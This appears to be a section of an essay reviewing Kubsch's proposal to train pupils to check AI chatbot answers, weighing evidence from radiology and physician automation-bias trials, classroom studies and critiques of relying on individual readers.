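The disposition to be vigilant helps only if the reader has some relevant knowledge. A pupil who doesn't know that energy is conserved will feel no conflict when a chatbot claims that each bounce of a ball uses up some energy. Kubsch argues that vigilance can still help learners who ask about things they don't know, because related knowledge is enough. A pupil who knows that energy is conserved can reject the wrong explanation even if they could not have given the right one.

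Expertise alone is not enough to protect people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment used images rather than text, and it can't show whether the experts noticed a conflict and ignored it, as Kubsch's account would suggest, or never noticed one.

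To build the disposition, Kubsch wants pupils to work with an AI that is sometimes right and sometimes confidently wrong, in a mix the teacher sets in advance. At first the teacher evaluates answers aloud, points out claims worth checking and supplies background knowledge. The teacher gradually withdraws this help until pupils check answers without prompting, but pupils are responsible for judging the answers from the first day. Kubsch contrasts this with cognitive forcing, in which the software controls when to interrupt users, and the protection ends when they switch to other software.

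That is also his main reason for relying on people's own judgment as the safeguard. A school can give its pupils a carefully designed tutor, but they will use commercial chatbots at home and after they leave. He thinks schools should still teach pupils to judge for themselves even if every chatbot became reliable, because education aims to make them competent.

### Unequal preparation and untested claims

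Kubsch worries that giving every pupil the same AI will widen the gap between them. Pupils who know less will notice fewer errors and more often question correct answers that clash with their misconceptions. Pupils with less contact with scientific practice are also easier to impress with jargon. He therefore wants teachers to give more support to those who need it. Where pupils distrust scientific-sounding language because of their community's history, he considers this distrust a useful start rather than a fault, but thinks they also need good grounds for trust.

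The evidence is mixed. Kubsch cites a classroom trial by Dai and colleagues (2025) in which, when AI use was on demand, the lowest achievers disengaged from it and the highest achievers benefited. But when use was compulsory and combined with hints, the lowest achievers benefited most. In research on customer-service workers, AI helped the least skilled most. Kubsch answers that these workers saw at once how customers responded, whereas a pupil who accepts a wrong explanation gets no such correction. His answer fits the feedback experiments well, though it suggests that better feedback might account for much of what he attributes to disposition.

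No trial has tested the teaching proposal as a whole. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has measured vigilance as a disposition in people learning from AI, or shown that it lasts after the support ends. The research he relies on mainly shows that pupils learn less when AI does the thinking for them. In one experiment, pupils who had used a chatbot that gave answers did worse on a later exam without it, while those who had used an AI tutor that withheld answers did about as well as pupils who had used no AI.

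### The case against relying on individual readers

Most people don't have time to check AI answers. Someone who spends five minutes checking each of 20 answers a day will spend 100 minutes and, if 5% of the answers are wrong, catch at most one error. A hospital or publisher can check an answer once for everyone who will use it. MedPath's copy of the physician trial's registry entry lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives as conditions that can make doctors less vigilant at work, and training doesn't remove these conditions.

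Information about a chatbot's reliability can help people who already have training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of them with deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which addition helped, and the lights would be less useful if the other models made the same mistakes as the chatbot.

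Critics also object that making users responsible demands too little of companies. Kubsch agrees that commercial incentives cause much of the problem, but replies that schools can't change how companies train their models, and that regulation and education complement each other. This is a good answer for a teacher deciding what to do in class, but a government would still need to know whether an extra million pounds would prevent more errors if spent on schools or on inspecting chatbots.

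Researchers at the MIT Media Lab studied people using AI to detect misinformation. They warn that tools that give quick answers may improve performance at the time but weaken people's own abilities, and suggest that tools that guide people with questions may be better for learning. A traffic light that is usually right could similarly leave a doctor less prepared for a case without one.

### New topics, new models and unprompted use

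Clerc and colleagues' workshop offers some evidence that training transfers to new topics, since pupils practised on other subjects and were tested on science. Kubsch predicts that the disposition will carry over between subjects but that the knowledge it needs will not. If so, a reader who can catch errors in chemistry might miss them in contract law but still know to ask someone else.

Trust learned from one model may be wrong for the next. The radiologists' first ten mammograms all came with correct suggestions, and errors appeared only afterward. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping its name and tone much the same, and a reader's experience with the old model may then lead her to trust the new one too much or too little. The people who learned to read a backwards confidence signal would have to unlearn that habit before using an accurate signal.

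It is hardest to test whether readers apply the training when nobody prompts them. Clerc and colleagues asked pupils after each answer whether it was correct, which itself prompted them to check. Kubsch argues that any test of this kind measures checking on request, and that questionnaires can't detect a check that never happened. He proposes giving pupils a science project to do with an AI partner, planting errors in its answers and recording whether pupils question them without being asked. Each error would contradict something the pupil had already shown they knew, so ignorance could not explain missing it. The researchers would also count how often pupils challenged correct answers, and look for the planted errors in their later explanations. The design depends on an accurate measure of what each pupil knows, and it would stop working if pupils guessed that the errors were deliberate.
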